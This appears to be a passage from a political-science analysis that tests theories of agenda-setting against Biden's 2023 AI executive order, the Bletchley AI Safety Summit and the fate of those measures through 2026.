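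### From a Springsteen song to the final review

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile that draws on two interviews with Reed, describes him as a centrist Democrat who had come to distrust the technology industry. He helped write California's 2018 privacy law, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay that called for repealing and replacing Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. In early 2021 he gave a colleague a list of technology problems to work on, with AI at the bottom.

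By spring 2023 AI was much higher on the agenda. *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (Diamond) reports that in early April aides showed Biden ChatGPT in the Oval Office and had it turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden ended the meeting by reminding them that AI should be a top priority. He also saw deepfake videos of himself that month, according to *How Obama helped president Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). In public he still sounded undecided. Asked on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Fortune, 2023).

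Senior officials began to meet two or three times a week. Reed chaired regular meetings with the national security adviser, the president's chief economic and science advisers, and others. By June they were planning executive orders and had started an inventory of existing regulations that could apply to AI. Starting from existing regulations fits Kingdon's account better than surveying every possible response would have.

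Barack Obama, whose White House had published a report on AI in 2016, also took part. An aide said he had met company leaders, campaigners and researchers, and Biden discussed AI with him over lunch in June. Landers and Barr's headline credits Obama with helping to draft the order, but they give examples only of meetings and advice. Aides to both presidents had some reason to make his role sound important.

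Biden reviewed the final version on 26 October. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, according to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023).

### The companies' promises in July

In May the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic. Biden told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Boak, 2023, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*). Officials asked the companies to return in a month with ideas for rules, and Reed's office then drafted a document the companies might accept.

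On 21 July seven companies announced voluntary commitments. They promised outside testing before release, protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. When some critics called the commitments toothless, officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

The policy window stayed open after these promises, although weak measures sometimes close it. Three months later, Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. The companies had already promised to do much of this work, which probably made it easier to demand reports about it. But the order did not make the promises binding, so a company could break its promise of outside testing without violating the reporting rule.

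### Did authority move from Congress to the White House?

In 2022 Congress seemed close to passing a general privacy law. Republicans insisted that it override California's law, and some Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected. The White House chose not to force the issue because it needed congressional leaders for other priorities, and the bill had failed by the end of the year. The profile of Reed argues that this failure convinced people that Congress could not keep up with the internet, and that the White House took the lead on technology as a result.

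This would be the kind of venue change Baumgartner and Jones describe. But the White House was making AI policy before the privacy bill failed. Donald Trump had signed executive orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, and Reed had overseen months of work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out in October 2022.

The timing does not fit well either. If the privacy bill's failure had shifted AI policy to the White House, officials there should have become much busier with AI around the end of 2022. Several people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried it was paying too little attention to AI. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, speaking in June 2023, said the answer would have been very different six months earlier, and described a "wake-up call" since ChatGPT.

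Congress also kept its legal authority. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950, and he could not repeal Section 230 or create a licensing agency by himself. At the signing he said that "we still need Congress to act" (Biden 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*). He asked legislators to limit the data that companies collect from children, a cause Reed had promoted for years. Reed, who was in charge of the order, thus had to leave some of his favourite proposals to Congress.

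The failed privacy bill may help explain why officials didn't wait for Congress, but it doesn't explain why they took up AI when they did. The evidence is better for a smaller shift inside the White House. The science office had written the Blueprint, but in 2023 the chief of staff's office ran the work and brought in economic and security officials. The break was not complete, because the head of the science office had reported to Reed.

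### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful dual-use models had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

At its full rate, a cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks:

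10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds

10⁶ seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it, the same training run would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as large would not have to be reported, but at full rate it could train a model past the threshold in about 116 days. The developer would then have to report the model. At full rate, the large cluster would take about 17 minutes to reach the lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

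A developer could avoid the cluster criterion, but not the model criterion, by dividing its machines between two sites, because the cluster criterion covered only machines in a single data centre.

The order published in the Federal Register required companies to report, but this reporting rule gave officials no power to stop a release. Biden made the requirement sound stronger, saying that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them. The choice of statute probably explains much of the rule's limited reach. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry, but licensing every frontier model would almost certainly have needed a new law.

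### RAND's proposals and the final text

On 19 April, six months before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Matheny, proposed a very similar reporting duty to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said the Defense Department could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order used the same Act to require reports on the same three things, but assigned the task to the Commerce Department.

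Matheny suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, this equals about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half the threshold in the order. He also suggested limits of 1,000 chips for a cluster and 100 billion parameters for a model.

On 19 September, Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), used the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which he said was several times more than anyone had yet used to train a system. The order's general threshold was the same figure, so it applied only to future models, which probably reduced opposition from companies.

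| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Require reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, good security, and identity checks on customers doing very large computations | Required reports on clusters, and told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers |
| Make developers of frontier models protect them from theft | Made developers report what protection they had |
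| Require independent assessments, and possibly hold back unsafe models | Made developers report red-team results |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour in its section on safety |
| Require identity checks on customers of gene synthesis services and buyers of synthesis machines | Encouraged suppliers to screen customers, and told funding agencies to require researchers to use suppliers that did |
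| Require screening of synthetic genetic material longer than, for example, 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening through the same rules on research funding, with no set length |

The cluster threshold was also looser than RAND's. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold.

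Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order addressed most of the same subjects, but it replaced several proposed requirements with reports or encouragement. RAND seems to have influenced the choice of subjects much more than the strength of the rules.

The matching figure of 10²⁶ is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because officials had been working on the order for months by September and Alstott could have taken the number from them. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because he gave it before officials told reporters that they were planning executive orders. But officials may already have been discussing the idea privately, and Matheny had worked in the White House until 2022.

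### How much did RAND write?

In a letter to Matheny, Cruz demanded a detailed account of RAND's role in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter relied heavily on Politico's December 2023 reporting. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped with the order, but a spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, saying that a senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and other staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety.

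A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise on request. This doesn't contradict Politico's account, because writing draft provisions at the White House's request is also a way of providing technical expertise. The remaining dispute is about how much the researchers wrote and how much of it the drafters used.

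Cruz, who had his own purposes, cited the grants from Open Philanthropy and Matheny's position on a trust that oversees Anthropic, and argued that the order served large AI companies and a campaign to censor Americans. His letter shows what he suspected and what he wanted RAND to disclose, but it does not independently confirm Politico's reporting. A funder's interest in a subject is also weak evidence that it chose the wording of a rule.

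The evidence comes close to passing the smoking-gun test for Kingdon's account. RAND's chief executive publicly proposed the same duty that the order imposes, under the same statute, and RAND admits that its staff helped with the order. Comparing earlier and later drafts would show how much of the wording came from RAND.

Specialists also had ties to the White House before RAND's work in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows from released records that Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny once directed, to work on AI policy in the White House. Buchanan became known as an architect of the limits on chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The records show that the White House had advisers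 who knew how to use computing power as a policy tool, but not who wrote the reporting requirement.

Matheny's proposal still came almost five months after ChatGPT's release. It combined older elements, perhaps in a new way, although the people who promoted it had worked on AI and security for years. Kingdon's account explains this well if "preparation" includes people and their contacts as well as finished proposals.

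### Old projects in a new order

The reporting duty takes up little of the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Other provisions came from work that had little to do with extinction or frontier models.

| Subject | What the order did | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and red-teaming | Told the standards agency NIST to write guidelines within 270 days | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and companies' own tests |
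| Foreign customers of cloud companies | Told Commerce to propose rules on reporting large training runs | An executive order of January 2021 |
| Watermarking | Asked for a report and guidance | The pause letter and the July commitments |
| Civil rights | Asked for guidance on housing, hiring and public benefits, and a report on criminal justice | The Blueprint and an order on racial equity from February 2023 |
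| Workers | Asked for reports on job losses and for advice to employers | The Blueprint's concern with surveillance at work, and pressure from unions |
| Skilled immigration | Told officials to speed up visas and continue revising the rules | A revision of visa rules that was already under way |

The provision on cloud customers is the best example of drafters reusing an existing text, in this case an order Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office, to help identify foreign hackers who rented American computers. Biden's drafters extended it to foreign customers who might train powerful AI models.

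Advocates also pushed for the provisions on civil rights and workers. Boak and O'Brien reported "significant pressure" from labour and civil-rights groups, and the American Civil Liberties Union met officials. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology spent the summer trying to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms, and said afterwards that the group was "thrilled" with the order. Most of these provisions produced guidance or reports, but it is hard to explain so many of them as a reaction to one frightening risk.

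This mixture looks a lot like the garbage can model from which Kingdon started. Once officials knew that Biden would sign an order on AI, agencies and outside groups had good reason to add projects they were already working on. The mixture also supports Baumgartner and Jones's prediction of a backlog. The visa provisions are especially good evidence, since people had reasons to want faster visas for engineers that were unrelated to fear of chatbots.

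Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, on a visit to Britain the same week as the order. The order did not create the institute, although people often discuss the two together. Commerce and NIST later led a consortium of 200 companies and other organisations to support its work, according to Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety*. Biden gave the institute a formal charter only in October 2024, in a national security memorandum. By then it had agreements to test new models from two developers before release, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

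The institute had forerunners in Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan and NIST's face recognition tests, but it also fits Baumgartner and Jones's expectation of new institutions.

### Cloned voices and a sunken submarine

The best evidence for the cascade theory is a memorable example of voice cloning that apparently passed from campaigners to an adviser and then to the president. In spring 2023, Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group Reed had helped to set up, told Reed that new tools could copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Reed later gave reporters the same figure when he described what had alarmed Biden, and Biden repeated it at the signing.

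But the danger was real. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers had described a system that could do this, so Biden might have heard the figure from someone else. He had also heard cloned voices and seen fake videos himself. This makes him a poor example of someone who believes in a risk only because others do.

Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-generated content. If that priority had determined the strength of the rules, those on watermarking should have been among the strongest. Instead, Commerce had 240 days to report on the available methods and 180 more to write guidance. The White House budget office had another 180 days after that to tell agencies how to label their own content. The last deadline fell in June 2025, 600 days after the signing and five months after Trump cancelled the order.

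None of these steps required a company to watermark anything. Biden told his audience that their families would know a familiar voice on the phone was real, but a criminal with a voice-cloning tool could leave out the label.

The reporting duty dealt with less vivid subjects, such as training runs and data centres, but it was compulsory and had a 90-day deadline. This counts against the idea that the most frightening examples determined the order's content. A defender of the cascade theory could reply that Biden used the strongest legal tool available for each problem and had no suitable statute for watermarking. Alarm would then still explain his priorities, even though the law largely determined how he could act on them.

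The film is much weaker evidence. Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Hagy and Jones (2023) presented the film as a key factor in their headline, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*. Reed had said only that if Biden was not already worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

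The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. By then Matheny had proposed the reporting duty, the pause letter had called for marking AI-generated content, and officials had said that executive orders were coming. The film could have made Biden more determined, but it came too late to have started this work.

Some provisions resemble the film's plot. The order's definition of dangerous models includes those that could evade human control, and companies had to report any tests for self-replication. But Sam Altman had already suggested testing whether models could copy themselves when he testified in May, before the film came out, which weakens the evidence that the film influenced the order.

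### How much can Reed's stories prove?

Reed said on the record that he had watched the film with Biden, so we have good reason to believe that he did. It is less clear whether the film changed the order, because Reed told the story while the White House was presenting the order to the public, and a president alarmed by a Tom Cruise film made a good news story.

Reed would probably have told the story even if the film had made no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 30 percent chance of telling it if the film had influenced the order and a 25 percent chance if it had not. Hearing the story would then multiply the odds that the film influenced the order by only 1.2.

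The accounts of the April demonstration are stronger. Diamond described it in June, more than four months before the signing, and Landers and Barr's later account also included deepfakes. Both accounts came at least partly from officials, but the earlier one was less likely to have been told to promote the finished order. Together they make it likely that seeing the technology increased Biden's interest.

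To show that the deepfakes changed a provision, we would need something like an aide's note asking for watermarking because of what Biden had seen, or drafts from before and after the demonstration. Even a note would show only why he wanted the provision, since the idea of watermarking was already public.

There is also little evidence that officials hid their doubts, as the reputational part of a cascade requires. The profile of Reed reports that economic officials worried about burdening American companies, while security officials worried about China and Russia. They argued about these priorities inside the White House. Rob Atkinson, who had worked closely with Reed years earlier, said publicly that the country was in a "tech panic cycle". But he ran a think tank friendly to the technology industry, so he risked less by saying so than a White House aide would have.

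### Six verdicts on the order

The reporting duty gives Kingdon's account its strongest support so far. The cascade theory explains Biden's interest in AI better than it explains the rules he signed. Punctuated equilibrium explains the breadth of the order, though much of the evidence for it also fits Kingdon's account.

| Observation | Evidence from this case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the proposals | Many provisions extended work from before ChatGPT, but the closest known forerunner of the full reporting duty dates from April 2023 | Favours multiple streams, with some new work in 2023 |
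| Who carried them into government | RAND proposed the reporting duty and helped with the order; civil-rights groups and unions pressed for other provisions | Strongly favours multiple streams for the reporting duty |
| Whether content follows vivid harms | Deepfakes helped make watermarking a priority, but it got weaker rules than large training runs | Favours a cascade on priorities, and counts against it on legal force |
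| Venue and image | The chief of staff's office took charge and officials talked more about danger, but Congress kept its authority and Reed had overseen earlier work | Some support for punctuated equilibrium, but not for a large shift from Congress |
| Official activity before 2023 | The White House already had the Blueprint and earlier orders on AI, though advisers thought it paid too little attention | Mixed; attention jumped, but policy did not start from nothing |
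| What remained once attention fell | A year later, the White House said agencies had completed more than one hundred required actions and companies were reporting; Trump then cancelled the order | Weak evidence against a quick retreat, since the same administration was judging its own work |

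## Testing the accounts on the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government thought it was too early to regulate the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. About ten weeks later, in early June, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a world summit on the safety of such models. In between, thousands of people signed the pause letter, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction. At first sight, this sequence fits the cascade theory better than either American case does.

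### From the white paper to the summit

The UK government set out its AI policy in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a policy document that often precedes legislation) dated 29 March 2023. It listed five principles, including fairness and safety, and asked existing regulators to apply them. The government planned no new regulator or immediate legislation, and wrote that it "would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper got little attention, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for humanity*, and people were soon talking about AI as an existential threat.

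| Date in 2023 | Step | What officials emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper | Innovation, and rules based on how people use AI |
| 24 April | £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | British capability, better public services and reliable models |
| 24 May | Sunak meets three AI chief executives | Risks up to "existential threats", and international cooperation |
| Early June | Announcement of the summit | AI safety as an international problem |
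| June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | Safety research, alongside the benefits of AI |
| 4 September | Objectives for the summit | Frontier AI in four objectives, good uses of AI in the fifth |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | Dealing with the risks in order to get the benefits |
| 1–2 November | Summit | Shared understanding of the risks, and testing |

The change is easiest to follow in the taskforce. In April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out plans to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. The government wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models. It also promised to develop safe and reliable models, but most of the announcement was about growth, health care and education.

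By the time Hogarth, a technology investor, took over the taskforce, officials were describing it as a leader of "vital AI safety research" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). They later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November its research team became the AI Safety Institute, while the work on public services and national capability stayed with the technology department. In a little over six months, safety had gone from one of the taskforce's several aims to the sole purpose of its replacement.

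The official language changed even faster. On 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They said afterwards that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (The National, 2023). According to Rappler, they also discussed voluntary measures by the companies and ways for countries to work together on safety and regulation.

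### What officials had already written down

British officials had considered extreme risks before the public warnings. The 2021 AI strategy mentioned the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence. The white paper proposed a central team to monitor dangers that no single regulator covered, including threats to biosecurity and "existential risks" from such systems. The pause letter is dated only a week before the white paper, and government papers usually take months to write and clear, so the letter probably did not influence this passage.

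The white paper also contained an idea close to the reporting duty that President Biden later imposed. Officials suggested monitoring the computation used to train large language models, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size", and asked the public whether measuring computation would be useful. They published this three weeks before Matheny of RAND proposed his version to the US Senate, so the idea of combining reporting with a size threshold is slightly older than the American evidence alone suggests.

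Officials cited specialists for some of this. They cited a 2022 submission from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, in the passage on computation, and Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan for governments to monitor AI elsewhere. The citations show that officials knew the specialists' work, but not that it changed their minds, and the note on Whittlestone and Clark concerns monitoring AI in general. Still, the link is firmer than most in the American cases.

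Britain did not adopt a reporting duty, even though the idea was in an official document, alarm was rising and Sunak's party had a majority. The duty would probably have required a new law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Britain responded to ChatGPT with an institute and a summit but held back from regulating the development of frontier AI. Kingdon's account can explain this by the lack of a minister willing to push for a law, but a prepared proposal and a frightening problem had still not led to one.

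### A declaration with 28 countries and no new duties

The summit brought together about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and China. (Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives the number as 29 states, which is right only if the EU counts as one.)

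The governments at the summit agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, and said that companies developing unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The agreement did not bind any government or company to do anything specific.

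Participants did raise stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several, including turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and presuming a model dangerous until it is proved safe. Participants agreed on the least demanding measures and put the stronger ones off to later summits, much as friction would lead us to expect. A summit has even more friction than a legislature, because a majority cannot outvote a country that objects.

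### Who agreed to test what

The testing arrangement involved a much smaller group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in the session on 2 November. China was not among them. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

The British organisers described the result more strongly than the participants' commitments justify. In the chair's summary, they called it an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the detailed statement, however, governments only recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". They would share results with other countries where this was safe and appropriate. The chair's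 summary adds that companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Neither document gave officials the power to stop a release.

If an evaluator had found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could have released it anyway, unless a law prevented this. The UK government was right that companies were no longer alone in judging whether their models were safe, but the companies still decided whether to release them.

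### An institute to reduce surprise

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in his speech on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. The government published the details a week later in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, research safety and help governments, companies and researchers share information.

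It was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions about release, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its early tests would cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as mounting cyberattacks or making weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
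- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself

The government offered to keep the taskforce's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the Institute still needed it. Hogarth stayed on as chair.

The Institute had much the same purpose as Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan, but its working arrangement was new. It depended on privileged access to companies' systems, which the plan did without. Leading companies had already promised the taskforce priority access.

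### A scientific report without recommendations

The British government also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Its writers would summarise existing research but not recommend policies. The countries at the summit agreed to support the report, and experts from those countries would advise the writers.

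Officials borrowed the report's approach from another field. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026), Stephen Clare, one of its later lead authors, compared the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Choosing Bengio gave a prominent campaigner an official role, but the report made no recommendations, so he had little room to campaign for a pause.

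| Output | Earlier basis | What officials put together in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | The OECD's AI principles of 2019, and the G20's version | The focus on frontier AI and the series of summits |
| Testing before release | Brundage and colleagues' 2020 advice on red-teaming and outside audits | The role for governments and the companies' agreement to take part |
| AI Safety Institute | Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan | The team, its access to unreleased models and its focus on dangerous capabilities |
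| Scientific report | International assessments of climate science | The report's subject, chair and advisory panel |

The institute had the most detailed forerunner, and the testing arrangement looks the most improvised. None of the earlier proposals described above called for a summit on frontier AI.

### Did alarm change Sunak's mind?

Cheung found that a sense of crisis and threat changed the British approach to governing AI, which supports the view that alarm mattered. Cheung used methods of policy analysis that emphasise the influence of ideas to examine how policymakers changed their approach after companies released generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. Cheung also suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital policy is becoming a distinct kind of power.

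The finding about crisis fits the change in official language between March and May very well. But all three theories allow for a perceived crisis. Kingdon would put it in the problem stream, and Baumgartner and Jones would call it a new policy image. A cascade also requires that people became alarmed because others were. An approach that emphasises ideas is better at detecting changes in how people described AI than at weighing those ideas against Sunak's other reasons for acting.

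The order of events counts against the simplest version of the cascade theory. Sunak and the chief executives mentioned existential threats on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. The statement cannot have caused the change in language, though it may have helped Sunak promote the summit in June. The pause letter and months of press coverage came early enough to have influenced him.

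Sunak also got his warning from people who knew the models at first hand, whereas the residents in the waste-dump example followed people who knew no more than they did. Listening to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei was reasonable, but their warnings were not fully independent, since the three belonged to a small field and read the same research. They also stood to gain if governments came to see them as responsible partners. A prime minister who counted their warnings as three separate pieces of evidence would have become more alarmed than was justified.

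Officials expressed doubts in public, which counts against the reputational part of a cascade. In the AI Safety Institute's founding document, Donelan called the existence of some risks "contentious and polarising". She quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's view that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, and she wanted the Institute to make the discussion less speculative. Ministers who feared looking complacent would have had good reason to avoid such language. The taskforce opened the summit with demonstrations, which the Institute later described as a way of grounding the discussion in evidence. Demonstrations can frighten people, but they also let an audience judge some evidence for itself instead of relying only on other people's fear.

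### Advisers near the prime minister

Sunak could change course in only ten weeks without panicking because he already had close advisers and a taskforce to build on. Officials had announced the taskforce before the white paper came out and had arranged for it to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By 24 April, a month before the meeting with the chief executives, Matt Clifford, the chair of a government research agency, was advising both ministers on the taskforce. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also had contacts in government.

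There is much less evidence about what these people told Sunak. Clifford's job gave him the opportunity to act as a policy entrepreneur, but the official announcements do not connect him to any particular output of the summit. The same is true of Hogarth, who also cannot have prompted the summit as chair, because he was appointed after it was announced. Briefing notes to Sunak from April and May would be far more useful than the press releases. If they contained a plan for a summit written before the pause letter, they would greatly strengthen Kingdon's account, whereas evidence that officials first suggested one in late May, because the newspapers were full of warnings, would support the cascade theory.

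### A diplomatic role for Britain

Another reason for Sunak to hold a summit was that his government wanted Britain to lead on governing AI. In the white paper, ministers had already said that Britain needed to "act quickly to continue to lead the international conversation", and they presented the country's freedom from EU rules as an advantage. Sunak later said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to Wikipedia's *UK AI Safety Institute*.

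Some observers were sceptical from the start. Improve the News' *Britain to host first global AI safety summit* set out a favourable reading of the announcement, that Britain was well placed to find a middle way between American and European regulation, and a sceptical one, that Sunak had made a calculated attempt to catch up with the United States and China and help the British technology industry.

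This ambition explains the form of Britain's response better than alarm does. A mainly frightened government would have had strong reasons to restrict dangerous models in its own territory. Britain instead got something close to what a government would have preferred if it mainly wanted influence: a well-publicised meeting, an international report and a research body that other countries could work with. The ambition also came before the alarm. In Kingdon's terms, Sunak already had a solution, British leadership, and he attached it to the problem raised by the warnings.

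Diplomacy explains the summit's subject less well. Sunak could have hosted a conference on technical standards or on AI in medicine, which interested his ministers at least as much in March. Alarm about frontier models made safety the obvious topic and probably made other countries' leaders more willing to come. Both explanations are therefore needed. The warnings alone might have led to a speech and a consultation, and the government might have sought a diplomatic role through a trade conference if there had been no warnings.

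### Critics of the agenda

Many critics thought the summit paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and to large companies. *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2024) presents the academic version of this criticism. It examines the first international initiatives on generative AI, namely the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD and the Bletchley summit. It draws on research about how governments frame problems and on Responsible Innovation, an approach in which the public helps decide what a technology is for.

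Ulnicane found that several overlapping bodies shared the work, but a few developed countries dominated it. The initiatives dealt mostly with managing risk and gave the public a limited role. Ulnicane adds in a shorter account, *Governance fix for generative AI?*, that the initiatives largely framed the debate as existential risks against immediate ones, and neglected the question of which social problems the technology should help to solve. Ulnicane calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with a technological fix, because experts try to settle a political question quickly and without the public.

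Responsible Innovation is a standard for how governments should behave, so the finding that these initiatives fell short is partly a value judgement. The factual part of the finding fits Bletchley fairly well. The declaration had signatories from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the governments in the session on testing were all wealthy. The statement from that session lists ten companies and no university, charity or trade union, although the organisers said that representatives of civil society had attended the discussions that day.

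The organisers answered that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on present harms, and that other bodies were already dealing with many of those harms, citing the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights and the Group of Seven's projects on disinformation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly defends Bletchley's narrow agenda as a complement to wider work at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. According to the UK Parliament, the government also said it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain before the summit.

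This answer is reasonable on the subject matter, since a two-day international meeting cannot cover everything and the Institute included bias and privacy in its testing plans. But according to the chair's summary, participants wanted present harms tackled with "the same energy" as frontier risks, so the complaint evidently had support among them. The organisers' answer on the companies was weaker. Officials needed access to models that only a few companies had, which was a good reason to invite those companies but not to give other groups a smaller part.

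The narrow agenda supports the cascade theory, which predicts that the most vivid danger will get the most attention. Loss of control over AI was more prominent at Bletchley than in Biden's order, where civil-rights groups and unions had secured provisions of their own. But diplomacy could also explain the agenda. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU had already taken up discrimination and privacy, so a host looking for a distinctive role had good reason to choose a subject that nobody else had claimed.

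### Six verdicts on the summit

Of the three cases, Bletchley best fits the cascade theory, mainly because of the speed of the change and the choice of subject. But the theory still has trouble explaining why so much alarm led to no new legal duties.

| Observation | Evidence from this case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the proposals | The Institute had a forerunner from 2021 and grew out of a taskforce that predated the white paper, but officials assembled the summit and the testing arrangement in months | Favours multiple streams on the Institute, and a cascade on the summit |
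| Who carried them into government | Officials cited specialists in March, and advisers and chief executives had direct access to Sunak, but no document ties one of them to a particular output | Favours multiple streams, weakly |
| Whether content follows vivid harms | The agenda concentrated on misuse and loss of control, while the outputs were mostly tests and research | Favours a cascade on the agenda, though Sunak's diplomatic aims could also explain it |
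| Venue and image | Official language moved from innovation to existential threats in eight weeks, the prime minister took the lead, and governments gained a new international forum | Favours punctuated equilibrium, more clearly than in the American cases |
| Official activity before 2023 | Britain had a national AI strategy in 2021 and consulted on regulation in 2022, but had planned no rules for frontier models | Mixed; the change of direction was sudden, but government interest in AI was not |
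| What remained once attention fell | By the end of the summit, Britain had a permanent institute with conditional funding, and South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits | Favours punctuated equilibrium provisionally, since new bodies are what it predicts |

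## Testing the accounts on what lasted after 2023

Official enthusiasm for AI safety cooled in 2024 and 2025 and returned in 2026, so we can test each theory's predictions for the years after a burst of attention. Kingdon's account predicts that adopted measures last while unfinished ones stall. Punctuated equilibrium predicts that new institutions survive, and the cascade theory predicts that officials retreat.

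| Product of 2023 | Fate up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Donald Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty |
| US AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still tests models |
| Summits | Continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) |
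| Scientific report | Became the International AI Safety Report |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework | Produced no law, though licensing returned in another senator's bill in December 2026 |

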